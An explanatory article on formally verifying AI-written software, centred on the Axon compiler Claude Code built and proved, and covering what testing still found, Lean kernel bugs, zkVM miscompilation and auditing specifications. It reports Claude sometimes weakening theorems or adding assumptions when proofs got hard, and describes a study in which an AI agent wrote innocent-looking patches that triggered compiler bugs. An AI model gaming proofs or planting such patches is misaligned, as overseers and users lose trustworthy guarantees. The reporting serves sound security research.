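A forecast based on other inputs cannot reveal a defect that only one exact input triggers. A mathematical proof can rule out such a defect because it covers every input. In *formal verification*, a developer writes a precise specification of what a program must do and proves that the program meets it, and software checks every step of the proof. This used to take experts years, but AI agents can now do much of the work. By May 2026, an agent had written a whole compiler and a proof that the compiler translates programs correctly.

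### Why a proof needs no samples

To verify the login function, a developer would have to prove that `accept` meets its one-sentence specification for every `issued` and `typed`. The proof splits into three cases. If the system has sent no code, the function correctly returns `False`. If the code is any number except zero, the function correctly compares it with what the user typed. If the code is zero, the function returns `False` even when the user types 000000, so it breaks the specification and no proof exists. Because the proof must cover every input, the developer reaches this case however rarely it occurs in use.

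A weaker specification would miss the defect. For example, if it required only that `accept` never lets in a user who typed the wrong code, the faulty function would meet it, and so would a function that rejects every login.

### What the agent proved about Axon

Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, supervised Claude Code for 34 days as it wrote the Axon compiler. Rinard (2026) reports in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* that Axon has 38,188 lines of Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Theorems and their proofs take up 30,997 of those lines. Rinard did not read the verified code.

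Axon translates a small language inspired by Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors. The first version of CompCert, a verified C compiler written by people, took about two person-years. But C is far more complicated than Axon's language, and Claude had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in its training data.

Claude proved three things about the translation:

- Whatever the compiled program does, the source program can do too.
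- The compiled program can only finish, stop at a division by zero, stop at an array access out of bounds, or run forever.
- Axon produces a compiled program for every well-formed source program.

Without the last theorem, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the other two.

The theorems depend on about 200 lines that define what source programs mean and about 500 that model the processor. The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the source text, or the printer, which writes the assembly code, and these add about 1,230 lines. A person therefore has to check about 1,900 lines instead of 38,000. Rinard scanned these lines and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

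### A certificate for each compilation

Claude proved the basic translation steps correct once, for all programs. The optimizations, which make programs faster, have no such proof. Instead, each one produces a *certificate*, an argument that the optimized version of the program being compiled does the same thing as the previous version. A checker, which Claude proved correct, tests the certificate against 31 conditions. If any condition fails, Axon discards the optimized version and continues with the previous one.

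Suppose a program sets `x = 2` and then `y = x * 3`, and an optimization replaces the second line with `y = 6`. The certificate states that `x` is 2 at that point and that `y` ends up the same in both versions. The checker substitutes 2 for `x`, gets 6 and accepts. If the program could also reach that line with `x` set to 5, the checker would reject the certificate.

A mistake in an optimization therefore makes the program slower instead of silently giving a wrong result. Axon's own code had such a mistake. It sometimes put two variables in the same processor register, so a useless value overwrote one the program still needed. The checker rejected the certificate.

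Certificates also make changes easier. Claude once took only minutes to write a new rule for assigning registers, and Rinard could use it immediately because it required no new proof. In a later comparison on three optimizations, Rinard found that proving each one correct for all programs took substantially more engineering effort than using certificates. The drawback is that Axon has to check certificates every time it compiles. One benchmark took 103 seconds to compile with optimizations and 1.1 seconds without.

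### What testing still found

In July 2026, Rinard tested Axon with random programs (*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, 2026). Claude Code wrote the tests and fixed the bugs they found.

| Part of Axon | Status | Found by testing | Repairs | Last tests after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model and assembly printer | Proof assumes the model and leaves out the printer | Defects in 6,760 of 8,200 instruction sequences | 5 | 4,600 clean |
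| Optimizations and certificate checker | Proved checker tests each optimization | 28 kinds of rejected certificate | 14 | 3,758 clean |
| Parser and source printer | Outside the proof | Failures in all 13.77 million programs | 4 | 18.1 million clean |

A few defects caused all these failures. Every program in the last row failed on its first line because the source printer declared each variable separately, while the parser required a single declaration. Apparently nobody had tested the printer and parser together.

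The theorems were still valid, but they described a processor that differed from the real one. Claude's model compared floating-point numbers by treating their bits as signed integers, which reverses the order of negative numbers, so −1 counts as less than −2. It also gave wrong results for shifts by more than 63 places. The printer introduced other errors after the proved steps. For some instructions, it always printed the same register, whichever one the proved code specified.

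During development, testing had also caught Axon using a register that macOS reserves. The processor model doesn't cover the operating system, so a proof could easily have missed this error.

Eight of the 14 repairs in the middle row changed the certificate checker, even though it had a proof. The proof guarantees that whatever the checker accepts is correct, but the checker can still reject sound optimizations. The other six repairs changed the optimizations or the certificates they produced. Rinard describes the optimized program itself as wrong in only one of the 14 cases.

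The agents repaired everything the tests found, for about $170 at list prices. The largest repair added 31 lines to the checker and 196 to its proof, and took 79 minutes. In two cases the agent's repair was to stop applying an optimization where its certificate had failed. Rinard examined each repair and found no sign that the agents had tailored it to the tests.

The theorems also need checking. During development, Claude sometimes responded to a difficult proof by weakening the theorem's conclusion or adding assumptions. Lean accepts a valid proof of the weaker theorem, so someone has to compare the theorem with what they originally wanted to prove.

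By the rule of three, 4,600 instruction sequences without a mismatch show only that the model of the processor disagrees with the real one on fewer than about one random sequence in 1,500. A theorem about every program therefore depends on a model whose accuracy is known only from sampling. The tests also did not check the proved steps for miscompilations.

### Six CPU-years of tests on CompCert

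Yang and colleagues used Csmith to look for bugs in CompCert and found six that silently produced wrong results. All six were in the unproved front end, which processes the source code before the verified steps. One affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true in C but came out false. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of this code.

Two other bugs came from the processor model, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the oversized numbers. Axon's printer had a very similar defect 15 years later.

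Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no bugs in its proved middle section, though they found bugs in the same section of every other compiler they tested. This is good evidence that a proof removes errors from the code it covers.

AI-written code produced a similar result in 2026, when ten agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million fuzzing runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code. The runs did expose a crash in the unverified archive reader and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

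### Errors in the checker and the tools beneath it

The program that checks proofs can itself be wrong. In Lean, a small core called the kernel does the final check. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even with the recommended checking tool. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had recently had another, and the Lean bug's discoverer showed that one proof could exploit both. Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone writing a proof in good faith would probably never trigger either kernel bug, but an agent trying to get a false theorem accepted might.

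A proof may also rely on more than the kernel, because Lean has an option to accept the results of compiled code as evidence. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function whose compiled version returned a whole string where its logical definition gave an empty one. With that option, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. Lean lists the reliance on compiled code as an extra assumption, so a careful reader can spot it.

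Axon is itself a Lean program, and its theorems are about the program's logical definitions. They don't cover the compiled code that users run, or the ordinary operating system and processor it runs on.

### A valid proof of the wrong program

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, produces another kind of proof, which shows that a program ran correctly on one input. Other people can trust the result without running the program again. Blockchains, for example, use such proofs. But the proof covers the compiled program, so it remains valid even if the compiler mistranslated the source code.

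In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) collected 88 known miscompilation bugs in the human-written compilers rustc and LLVM. Test programs written to trigger these bugs produced wrong outputs for 48 of them on a zkVM called SP1 and for 46 on another, Jolt. The researchers ran the programs without generating the proofs, which take a lot of computation and would have certified the same outputs.

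Existing programs rarely hit these bugs by accident. The researchers compiled 13 real programs with and without the fix for each bug, which gave 552 buildable pairs. The two compiled programs were identical in 447 pairs and differed only in layout in nine more. In the other 96 pairs, both programs gave the same results on every input tried, but no program had more than 83 test inputs.

An attacker can trigger the bugs on purpose. An AI agent wrote patches that looked like ordinary improvements and kept the source code correct, but triggered a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 12 of 366 attempts, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Four of the patches led to wrong outputs. In an image editor, the agent's patch made the program skip darkening when the brightness setting was −128, so a proof would have certified an unchanged photo as darkened.

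Neither reviewing the source code nor proving it correct would catch such a patch. No verified compiler exists for Rust, which these programs are written in. Tan and colleagues suggest checking each compilation instead, as Axon does for its optimizations. That approach suits zkVMs because their programs are rarely rebuilt.

### How much software has a specification

Most ordinary software has no specification precise enough to prove the code against. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls this lack of formal specifications a key bottleneck. The nearest thing in many projects is a property-based test, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, for example that decoding an encoded message returns the original. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,413 of these tests from Python projects and automatically translated 2,623 of them (35%) into Lean specifications.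 Better tools might translate more, but most code has no such tests.

Some teams now write specification documents for coding agents, mostly in English, and few people seem to check them. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found that 98.3% of 36,888 specification files had a single author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to specific lines.

AI can write formal specifications too, but they are often wrong. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.1% of real software issues, yet 63.6% of the specifications it wrote failed an audit. Even for the issues it resolved, 58% of its specifications failed.

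### Auditing the specifications

Experts also make mistakes in specifications. *VeriContest* (2026) is a set of 1,006 programming problems with formal specifications, 132 of which (13.1%) needed corrections. Its developers found 60 of these by turning part of each specification into a program and testing it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written encryption program that stored two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proof succeeded because the specification had the same mistake, and tests of the larger versions revealed it.

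Trying to write a proof can reveal some errors in a specification. *Vero* (2026) reports that some specifications that no program could satisfy passed expert review, and the problem was found only when an agent attempted the proof. A proof attempt does not expose a specification that demands too little, because a wrong program can still be proved to meet it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program that is required only to return its output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification.

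A company with 100,000 proved functions would therefore have to audit their specifications. As with code changes, if an auditor checked a random sample of 3,000 and found no errors, about 100 of the 100,000 could still be wrong. If the specifications were as faulty as VeriContest's before correction, the auditor would find about 390 errors in the sample. The audit gives an error rate per specification, not per run.

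AI could read all 100,000 specifications. Amster and colleagues have one model translate each specification into English without seeing the original request, and another compare the translation with the request. On specifications in Dafny, another verification language, this caught 94.5% of the wrong ones but flagged 8.3% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 100 of the company's specifications were wrong, the models would catch about 95 and raise about 8,300 false alarms. Real errors may also be harder to catch than the mostly planted ones in this benchmark.
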